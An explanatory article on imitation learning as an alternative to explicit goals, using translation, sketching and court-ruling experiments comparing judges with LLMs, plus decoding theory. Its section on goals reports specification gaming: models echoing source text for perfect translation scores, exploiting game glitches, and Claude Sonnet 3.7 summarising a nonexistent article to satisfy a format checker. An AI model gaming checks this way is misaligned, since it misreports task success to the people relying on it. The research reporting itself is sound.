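# Imitation learning from human decisions: training AI to predict what a person would do instead of giving it a goal

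## Learning from records of what people did

Imitation learning is a way of building AI systems from records of human behaviour. A developer collects examples of what people did in particular situations, trains a model to predict those actions, and then has the model take the actions it predicts. Translation and speech transcription software were developed with this method. Language models begin their training with a version of it, predicting text that people wrote.

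The main alternative is to give the system an explicit goal, a written objective or score that it is trained to maximise. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, and it works extremely well where a good score exists. In chess, the score is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that practised against themselves with that score came to beat the best humans and the best earlier programs, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for working out people's preferences from their choices.

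Most work, unlike chess, has no precise rule for judging success. A bilingual reader can usually tell a good translation from a bad one, but nobody has a formula for the difference. The same is true of a recognisable drawing of a cat or a sound court ruling. There are many examples of people doing each of these tasks, and an AI can be trained to copy them without a formula. This leaves open which human mistakes the AI will also copy, and whether doing what a person would do makes it safe.

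### Why goals are hard to write down

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is meant to clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot's reward has to be a function of its sensor data, and it isn't clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles would correspond to a scrambled egg. The designer can write a rough approximation, but a robot that maximises it will often score well without scrambling the egg.

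Making the learner more capable doesn't solve this problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a system that learns to play video games by maximizing its score. If a glitch in the game yields enormous scores, a weak learner never finds it and learns to play the game, while a strong learner finds it and exploits it instead of playing as the programmers intended.

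In a recent case from translation, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used quality-estimation models to try to improve language models on languages that have few human translations to learn from. Quality-estimation models score a candidate translation against its source sentence, without a human translation for comparison. One of the best, MetricX, gives scores from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. For an English sentence about gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese, it gave a Korean version −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08, both close to perfect. In some language directions, models trained against such scores ended up just repeating the source sentence, which gets a perfect score.

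The team repaired the reward in several rounds, first adding a term that checks whether words in the source have counterparts in the output and vice versa. This catches omissions and padding, but a model could still score well by translating into the wrong language, so they added a language detector. The word-matching term also rewarded words copied straight from the source, which encouraged mixed-language output. The detector alone struggled to spot this, so they added another tool to mask the stray stretches first. The final reward is −25 for any output in the wrong language, and otherwise the quality score plus 20 times the word-matching score. The resulting model beat the strongest earlier model of its size in a test of 1,414 language directions, but each fix addressed a failure that somebody had already noticed.

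Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, or reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings to test for it. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The model can tell from the prompt that the checker tests only whether an answer is in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a summary of a nonexistent article. Every frontier model they tried gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair the later model gamed more, by 32% to 170%, which is what Taylor and colleagues were worried about. Some of the increase reflects greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into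 a task to cheat at it.

Further training against the same score does not fix the problem either. In the small text-based worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models earned high visible reward while failing a hidden safety objective. Reinforcement learning did not correct these failures because the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward before they encountered the safe one.

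### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A demonstration is a recorded pair (s, a): a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. That person is the demonstrator. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, π(a | s) for short. A reward is a number r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

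r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner gets there by acting, seeing what reward comes back, and adjusting.

An imitator learns to predict the demonstrator's action and then takes the action it predicts. It has no reward function r. The simplest way to build an imitator is behavioural cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes in a few steps. The developer collects demonstrations, picks a type of model for the policy, such as a neural network, and picks a loss, which measures how far the policy's predictions are from what the demonstrator did. The developer then adjusts the model until the loss is low. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a spam filter on labelled emails. The learner never tries out actions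 during training. Because the loss measures only distance from the record, an imitator trained on translations learns from the bad ones as much as from the good ones.

Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation" broadly, including methods that first infer a reward from the demonstrations and then maximise it. Rawat and Rust use it only for direct copying. The narrower definition is more useful for studying what happens when a system has no reward to maximise.

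### Translation, drawing and judging

In translation, the input is a text in one language and the recorded output is a human translator's version in another. The goal is unclear because a sentence can have many good translations. Some stay closer to the original wording while others read more naturally, and which is better depends on whether the text is, say, a contract or a joke.

The online game *Quick, Draw!* provides unusually clean records of how people draw. The input is the name of an object, and the output is what a player drew in under 20 seconds. *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) turned these sketches into a dataset with 70,000 training examples for each kind of object. The dataset stores each sketch as a list of pen movements, so it records how the person drew as well as the finished picture. Each movement has a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a marker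 for whether the pen is down, the pen is lifted or the drawing is finished. The larger collection in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) has 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts from 236 countries and territories, with 41.3% of the sketches from the United States. People in different places draw the same thing differently, so there is no single way a person would draw it.

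Scoring a drawing by whether an image classifier recognises it may be unreliable, because a system that maximised the classifier's confidence in "cat" could produce images that no person would take for a cat. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that uses drawing as its example of imitation, describes a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph as a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers added a tiny, calculated change, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

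For a court ruling, the input is the case file, which includes the evidence, the arguments, and the relevant statutes and earlier decisions. The recorded output is the judge's decision. Even experts who have read the whole file disagree about which decision is right, and the obvious scores don't measure whether it was. The rate at which higher courts overturn a judge measures agreement with those courts. Whether a released defendant offends again is one consequence of a bail decision, but it doesn't show whether the decision was fair.

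### Four ways to direct a translator

A developer who wants a good translation system can ask people for a formula that scores translations, but the formula will leave out whatever its author didn't think of or couldn't measure. The best-known formula, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. It is easy to compute, but *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) points out that it can mark down a good paraphrase for using different words. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations available and that the metrics don't capture this. When Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the early results of a translation competition, they warned that automatic scores might favour systems that re-rank their own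 candidate outputs, and they left the official ranking to human judges.

Alternatively, the developer can collect translations, infer the reward that would explain them, and train a system to maximise that reward. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. An inferred reward can carry over to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot learning from an expert's routes across a city. A clone learns to turn right at a certain junction, but that doesn't help it at a junction the expert never visited. A system that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used a similar method on 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

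The method assumes that people act to maximise some reward. Taylor and colleagues call this assumption faulty, since people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". A translator who keeps splitting long sentences may value clarity, or may have a deadline. Even if the demonstrator is perfectly rational, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, because no choice is then worse than any other. The method therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among the possible rewards, which the demonstrations can't supply.

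Ratings ask less of people. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A model then learned to predict a reward for each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, it took the chance that a person prefers the first to be

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and adjusted its predictions to fit the recorded choices, while a second model learned by reinforcement learning to earn the predicted reward. With 900 comparisons and under an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Nobody could have demonstrated that with a human body, and nobody had a formula for it. For translation, the rater would compare two versions of a sentence.

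Ratings don't cover behavior the raters haven't seen. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Collecting new ratings throughout training fixed this, but it doesn't fix faults that raters can't detect. MIRI's talk gives the example of plagiarism in a story, where copying a passage can be easier than detecting the copy.

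Inferring a reward and learning from ratings are similar methods. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models both as a person choosing from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its hidden reward. The person has two options in a comparison and every possible course of action in a demonstration. Both methods give the developer an estimate of the reward and a system that maximises that estimate, even where it is wrong.

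Copying needs only people's translations, without a formula, raters or a theory of what the translators were after. It doesn't specify which features of their work matter, or what to do with a text unlike any in the record. In the experiments of *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, systems that learned from reference translations got the highest BLEU scores, above a system that used reinforcement learning on other measures of quality. The paper's explanation is that training on references can favour their surface wording. Copying is also no use where people can't do the task, as with the backflip, and Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where practice is easy, for instance in a good simulator. Translation is close to the ideal case for copying because there is a huge stock of competent human work to learn from.

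### How common copying already is

*How common is imitation?* (2016), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that imitation is a common technique. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the photographs, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. Imitation looks rarer than it is because few researchers describe their work this way. Christiano's exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which get a lot of attention from people who study the control of AI.

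Calling this imitation is open to a minor objection, since a label on a photograph usually stands in for a fact about the photograph, and the developer would rather have the fact. Christiano granted that imitation may not be a useful way to think about such training, but held that the two are equivalent for purposes of control. He thought these methods might stop working as developers scaled them up, and that developers would then replace or supplement them. Developers did supplement imitation in the reasoning models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, first training them to predict human text and then adding reinforcement learning.

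A few months later, Yudkowsky (2016) defined the idea in *Imitation-based agent*. The central loop of an imitation-based agent is to output behaviour as close as it can to what a reference human would do, whereas an ordinary agent observes, predicts the results of its options and acts. Yudkowsky was interested in imitation because supervised learning makes this behaviour much easier to define, and because it might remove many of the bad behaviours that come from pursuing goals and that the human would plainly never engage in. He credited the invention to Christiano, who called the simplest version a "copycat" in Arbital's *Against mimicry* and meant it as the base case for schemes in which an AI imitates a person who already has AI help.

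In another essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Christiano grouped imitators with systems that take the action their user would most approve of and systems that take the action their user would prefer in the short term. He wrote that all of them have only as much foresight as the user. The choice of human therefore matters a lot. Taylor and colleagues suggest aiming for what a trusted person would do after some time to think, whereas a court archive records what particular judges decided in the time they had.

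## Whose decision is predicted: the target tested on court rulings

To train a system to do what a person would do, a developer has to choose which person. Suppose 60% of a court's judges would grant a particular request for more time to file an appeal. The developer could train the system to predict the decision of one named judge, a randomly chosen judge, the majority, or a hypothetical judge with more time and knowledge than any of the real ones.

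An imitator of a random member in effect picks a judge at random for each request and rules as that judge would. It grants about 60 of the requests and refuses about 40, although nothing distinguishes them. An imitator of the majority grants all 100. A copy of one consistent judge grants or refuses all 100, depending on the judge. The 60% figure doesn't show what a better-informed judge would do, because another week of reading might persuade the majority of the minority's view.

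Sampling from the group preserves the court's disagreements, but it also makes them arbitrary for the people affected. If the court splits 60 to 40 on every request of a certain kind, two identical applicants get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority imitator gives them the same answer. It also agrees with a randomly chosen judge more often, 60% of the time against 52% for the sampler (0.6² + 0.4²). But under the majority imitator, the view of 40% of the judges never affects the outcome of these requests.

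The majority view on each issue in a case can also conflict with the majority verdict. Suppose a claim succeeds only if a contract was valid and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and a third accepts only that the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges accept each point, but two would reject the claim. An AI that followed the majority on each point would therefore uphold the claim, while one that imitated the majority's verdict would reject it.

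A model trained to predict one judge avoids these puzzles, but it needs a large record of that judge's rulings and reproduces the judge's quirks. Predicting what a better-informed judge would decide, the kind of target Taylor and colleagues recommend, may be the most attractive option, but a developer would have to pay people to produce such decisions or extrapolate from existing ones.

### The judge at the controls

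A judge hears witnesses and can ask questions, while an AI gets a file and produces text, so it isn't obvious what a judge would do "in the AI's situation". Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, addresses this by supposing that the user operates the AI by remote control. The user still acts in their own interest, but their outputs have exactly the AI's format. In a court, this could mean that a judge types each ruling into the box where the AI's ruling would appear. The AI then predicts what the judge types, including any rulings the judge rushes before a holiday.

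The person being imitated may know things that the system can't see. Christiano expects the system to handle this by predicting the person's behaviour from whatever inputs it has. Suppose every judge on a court behaves alike, granting 90% of requests from applicants who seem sincere at the hearing and 30% of requests from the rest. Half of the applicants seem sincere, but the files don't record which half. An imitator that has only the files would see identical requests granted 60% of the time, as it would in a court whose judges disagree.

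Without a recording of the hearing, a system that samples its decisions will grant the right number of requests, but without regard to sincerity. If it always grants, it will match the judge 60% of the time. A system with the recording could match the judge 80% of the time by granting the sincere requests and refusing the others. Missing information limits how accurately a system can copy people's decisions, and can also cause it to learn the wrong reasons for them. One remedy is to collect demonstrations from people who see only what the system will see. Experiments that give judges and language models the same documents come close to this.

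### Judges, students and GPT-4o

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real international tribunal case, with small changes. They used legally irrelevant details to make the defendant either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and they also varied a weak precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal issue. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

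Law professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendants' characteristics. With only about eight judges for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent, but the effect of sympathy was large enough to detect.

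*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, while the students' decisions did the opposite. Even "what a legally trained American would do" is therefore too vague to serve as a target, because it describes both groups.

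Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Precedent affected it strongly and sympathy did not, as with the students. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, also by Posner and Saran, describes their attempts to make it behave more like the judges. Some prompts asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and others told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

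The request to predict a panel's decision matters most here because it explicitly asks for imitation. If GPT-4o had a good model of how judges decide such cases, this prompt should have brought it out. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner explained the failure in a 2026 lecture by saying that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judges' opinions, without access to the motives behind it. The 2016 experiment fits this explanation well, because a model that read only those judges' written reasons would conclude that precedent had decided the case. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on people's ratings of its answers, and raters may prefer tidy applications of a rule.

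### A car accident and a choice of law

Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), uses a more ordinary case, a lawsuit over a car accident. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case. The experiment varied the state whose court heard the case (Wyoming or South Dakota), the state where the accident happened (Kansas or Nebraska), and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. The judges had to work out which state's law applied. Some worked under a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. The others had an open standard, which picks the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

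Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the firm rule constrained them more than the open standard. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. This time, though, sympathy had no detectable effect. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted under the same title, the researchers also report some bias towards plaintiffs.

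Posner and Saran gave the case to newer models, including GPT-5. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. A mistake here means a departure from the law, though Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from an open standard may be using discretion the standard allows.

The two experiments found similar results for the models but different results for the judges. An imitator based only on the judges in the war crimes case would respond to sympathetic parties and so get the accident case wrong. Judges departed from the law in both cases, for reasons that varied with the case, so a copy of them is much harder to build by instructing a model than by training it on their actual rulings.

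### Law against justice, and the average sentence

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the same tendency on a larger scale. They ran six experiments with short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation, and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

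The human participants balanced law and justice, but the models mostly didn't. When the researchers told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. In one condition, the researchers asked the models to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding the cases themselves. This made the models somewhat less formalist, a larger change than Posner and Saran got from a similar prompt, but they remained far more rigid than people.

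Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's, which narrows down which target the models could be predicting. A system that sampled from the group would give different answers to the same case about as often as judges disagree with each other. These models give nearly the same answer every time, as a system that imitated the majority or one person would, and the answer is often one that the judges wouldn't give.

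For sentencing, the group average is another possible target. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study used the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models came closer to it than the judges did, so the study suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

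That comparison favours anything consistent and moderate. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they miss it by 2.4 years on average. A machine that gives every such offender 10 years, without reading the file, misses by only 2. The result does show that the models' sentences fell in a sensible range, which a bad system wouldn't manage. Being near the average would mean being right if the judges' differences were accidents that cancel out, but averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

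### A text predictor is not yet a copy of a judge

Developers trained these models to predict a vast amount of varied text, including statutes, textbooks, student essays and forum arguments, rather than judges' decisions alone. They then trained them further to be useful assistants. The experiments show that asking such a general model to act as a judge doesn't make it decide as a judge would, but they leave open whether imitation learning on court records would work.

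A direct test would train a model to predict particular judges' rulings from their case files, then check it on later cases. The files would have to be the ones the judge had before ruling. The summary of facts in a published opinion would be unsuitable, because the judge wrote it knowing the outcome and may have picked the facts that support it.

The training data also has to match the target. Spamann and Klöhn's judges each gave a decision and a written justification, which suggested different reasons for the ruling. An imitator trained mainly on the decisions would favour sympathetic defendants, while one trained mainly on the justifications would rule as GPT-4o did. A copy of the whole judge would favour the sympathetic defendant and then write an opinion that never mentions sympathy.

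### Error or wisdom

Whether an AI should copy the judges depends on why they departed from the law. *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes the columnist Jason Willick, who wrote that the result shows either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom" and added that the two might be the same thing.

The judges' votes followed characteristics of the defendant that the researchers chose and that had no legal bearing on the appeal, which is a reason to think the judges erred. If the judges had thought this influence proper, they could have defended it in their reasons, but they didn't. Defendants have the same right to a correct ruling whether they come across well or badly on paper.

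Posner and Saran instead lean toward favoring the human judges. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport reproduce, they argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so it is a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. They note that most people would not consider those students qualified for the job.

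The argument from the students is weaker than it looks. Judges may be better than students overall, because they assess witnesses well or know how a ruling will work in practice, but still be worse at ignoring an irrelevant detail. Experience could have taught them when to bend a rule, or made them careless about rules. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it varied only how likeable the defendant was. A better test of wisdom would vary how much harm the rule would do.

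Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a practice that resembles neither result. When the law and the evidence compel a bad precedent, Norton follows the law, but may rule from the bench to avoid a written opinion, add a footnote, or urge the higher court to reconsider. Norton also warns lawyers in advance that they may not like the outcome and suggests settling. Little of this would appear in a dataset of cases and rulings, and a case that settles after such a warning has no ruling to copy.

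The developer of an imitator can't stay neutral between the two readings. Copying the decisions unchanged means accepting the departures as wisdom. If the developer instead removes departures from the record as errors, somebody has to decide which ones to remove, and that takes a view about what good judging is, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether a prediction can be a ruling

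In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object to using language models to find the "ordinary meaning" of words in a law. Some US judges hold that a law means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean, and a model trained on huge amounts of ordinary writing looks like a good way to find that meaning. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Here the model is used to predict how the public would read a word rather than how a judge would rule, but much of the argument also applies to predicting rulings.

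Predicting decisions still requires value judgments, but it changes where they are made. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams used ChatGPT to study the rule "no vehicles in the park". An earlier survey had asked 2,800 English speakers whether things like bicycles and ambulances are vehicles. Engel and McAdams tried different prompts and chose one that asked how many of the survey's participants would call each object a vehicle, because its answers matched the survey well. Pruss and Allen object that the two picked the answer they considered correct and then engineered the prompt to reproduce it. If every judge used the same prompt, rulings might become more consistent, but choices made by the prompt's author and the model's developers would decide cases. So would the choice between predicting a sampled judge, a majority or an average.

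Their other argument applies even if the prediction is perfect. A judge who decided a case by polling the public, using a model to predict the poll, or flipping a coin would avoid personal bias but wouldn't be doing the job, which under the US Constitution is to decide the case by their own reasoning. Afrouzi similarly argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's decision would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of rationale that a valid decision needs.

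The comparison with a coin is almost literal for the sampling imitator, which refuses 40% of identical requests by a weighted random draw. Posner told his audience that in close cases "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". The majority imitator and the copy of one judge don't decide at random, but the rest of the objection still applies to them. The objection is about authority, though, so it has little force where nobody needs the decision-maker to be accountable for reasons. For example, someone reading a translated manual doesn't mind if the translation came from correlations, as long as it is right.

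### Predicting individual people

Pruss and Allen also review the use of language models in place of survey respondents. Researchers prompt a model to answer as a member of some group and compare its answers with real ones. The correlations are often notable, on topics from political candidates to global warming. But Santurkar and colleagues found "substantial misalignment" on a range of political questions, and people over 65 were among the groups the models represented worst. Lee, Montgomery and Lai found that models portray racial minority groups as more homogeneous than white Americans. A system with that fault might predict a group's typical answer correctly but still fail to imitate a random member, because it would understate how much the members differ.

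Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to do better by training a model for the purpose, Centaur, which they described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each record is a plain-English transcript of what one participant saw and chose, trial by trial. Centaur can therefore use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one, so its target shifts from a random participant towards that particular person as the session goes on. For participants it had not seen in training, it predicted choices better than the original Llama did and, in nearly every experiment, better than the specialised models psychologists had designed for the task.

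This is good evidence that training on people's actual choices closes much of the gap that prompting leaves. But these choices are much simpler than court rulings. A typical participant picks repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and almost everything they know about the task is in the transcript. Judges also draw on years of experience that isn't in the case file, and few leave a record of hundreds of near-identical decisions.

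Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy means it works the way people do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested it on altered prompts, deleting the task instructions or replacing them with an order to give a particular answer. A person would respond to the new order, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers rather than on understanding the task. Such a model can closely match recorded decisions and still fail when a situation changes in a way that any person would notice.

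## What prediction training rewards

Developers usually score a model's predictions with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. If the model gave that action a 90% chance, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 10% the loss is about 2.3, and at zero it is infinite.

Log loss is lowest when the probability a model gives to a mistake matches how often people make it. Suppose many people have translated the Spanish sentence "Estoy embarazada", which means "I'm pregnant" but looks as if it should mean "I'm embarrassed". In the record, 90% of the translations are right and 10% make the obvious mistake. A model that gives these translations probabilities of 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.33 (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.3). A model that gives them 99% and 1% would be a better translator, but its average loss is 0.47, because its loss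 on each mistake in the record is 4.6 instead of 2.3. A model that gives the mistake zero probability has an infinite loss.

The gap between 0.47 and 0.33 is the KL divergence from the people to the second model. If p(a) is the share of people who take action a, and q(a) is the probability the model gives it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where the sum covers every possible action. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Average log loss equals this divergence plus a fixed amount, here 0.33, which depends only on how much people differ from one another. Training therefore can't reduce the loss below 0.33, and it gets there by matching the people.

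The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, it is about 0.14 measured from the people to the model, KL(p‖q), and about 0.07 measured from the model to the people, KL(q‖p). KL(p‖q) heavily penalises a model for missing something people do, while KL(q‖p) heavily penalises it for doing something people don't.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show that behavioural cloning uses the first order, and give an example where this causes a crash. A racing driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner can only represent its steering as a single bell curve of fixed width, so it centres the curve between the two sides to cover both, and drives into the obstacle. Under the second order it would pick one side, which Ke and colleagues argue is enough for many tasks. *A Divergence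 Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesises that settling on part of the demonstrator's behaviour helps most when demonstrations are scarce. The crash also depends on the learner being limited to a single bell curve. A model that can represent two separate peaks learns both routes without steering between them.

### Choosing one output

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible translation, but a user wants only one. The system can sample, which means picking an output at random according to the probabilities, but then one user in ten gets a translation saying the speaker is embarrassed. It can instead choose the most probable output, which is always right in this example. Or it can lower the temperature before sampling, which means raising each probability to a power above 1 and rescaling, so that likely outputs become more likely. Squaring,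 for example, turns 90% and 10% into 98.8% and 1.2%. Lowering the temperature is one way a model can outperform the people it learned from.

Whether it is better to sample from the model or take its most probable output depends on the kind of mistakes in the record. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a hypothetical collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A model that has learned this collection perfectly makes about ten errors per sampled story, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any misspelling.

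Their other example goes the opposite way. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, so each has a tiny probability. Suppose one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten useless outputs, such as a blank page. Each useless output is then far more probable than any particular good abstract, so even a perfect model's most probable output is useless. Sampling from the model would produce a useless output only once in a trillion draws.

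### The most probable translation is often empty

Translation models have the second problem. They predict a translation one word at a time, and the probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words. For years the standard approach was to look for the most probable translation. No system can check every candidate, so most used beam search, which builds the translation from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial versions at each step.

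Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a way to find a model's most probable translation. A translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so adding a word can only lower it. Their program therefore discards a partial translation as soon as it is less probable than the best complete one so far. They tested it on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. The most probable translations had a BLEU score of 2.1, against 30.3 for beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was usable largely because of those failures.

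Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve the problem, because many of the top-scoring translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing each translation's score by its length produced translations of about the right length. On the sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could run this search, this method scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 from ordinary beam search.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives the example of a German sentence with a 20-word English translation. The model gave each correct word a probability of about 60%, so the whole translation had a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. An empty translation takes only one prediction, that the sentence ends immediately, and the model gave that a higher probability, about 1 in 12,000.

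Shi and colleagues trace the problem to two design choices. The first is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the recorded word a probability of 90% instead of 100%. This slightly lowers the probability of every correct word, and the reductions compound over 20 words. The second is that every sentence ends with the same end marker. The marker is very common in the training data, so the model gives it some probability even at positions where it never occurs. When they gave each sentence length its own end marker, the share of empty German-to-English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

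The training data contained no empty translations, so any probability the model gave them was an error. Log loss barely penalizes an error this small, because giving a probability of 1 in 12,000 to something that never happens adds less than 0.0001 to the loss on a sentence. But that error alone can determine the result of a search for the most probable output.

Stahlberg and Byrne regarded the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed them more to the rule for choosing an output. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from their own translation models. The empty string never came up for most sentences, and it came up 1.2 times on average for the rest. The samples also matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search output did. For more than a third of the English-to-German sentences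 held back from training, all 1,000 samples were different. When probability is spread this thinly, the most probable output is very weak evidence of what the model has learned.

Eikema and Aziz's argument is stronger, although Shi and colleagues show that the models had real faults too. The problem also occurs outside translation. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable response of Meta's LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The exceptions were mostly factual questions with a single answer, where the probability is divided among fewer possible responses. For two versions trained further on complete responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

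Sampling isn't a good way to translate either. On Eikema and Aziz's test sentences, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, while beam search averaged 28.6. They therefore tried an older method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples (30 in their case), compares each with all the others, and outputs the one most similar to the rest on average. An empty string resembles none of the others, so it isn't chosen. This method scored 28.8 overall. It scored higher than beam search for languages with little training data, but lower between English and German.

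Eikema and Aziz point out that taking the most probable output is a special case of this method, in which two translations count as similar only if they are identical. That standard is reasonable for a judge's choice between granting and refusing a request, but in translation a near-identical sentence is usually just as good.

*When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) describes two widely used methods that developed from this approach. Both generate many candidates. One then runs the comparison above with a learned measure of similarity, and the other picks the candidate that a quality-estimation model scores highest. Earlier work had found that such methods agree with human judgements better than beam search does. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and found that the benefit of more candidates varies a lot between sentences.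 With 128 candidates, about 60% of sentences had at least 95% of the improvement they would get from all 1,024, while others kept improving.

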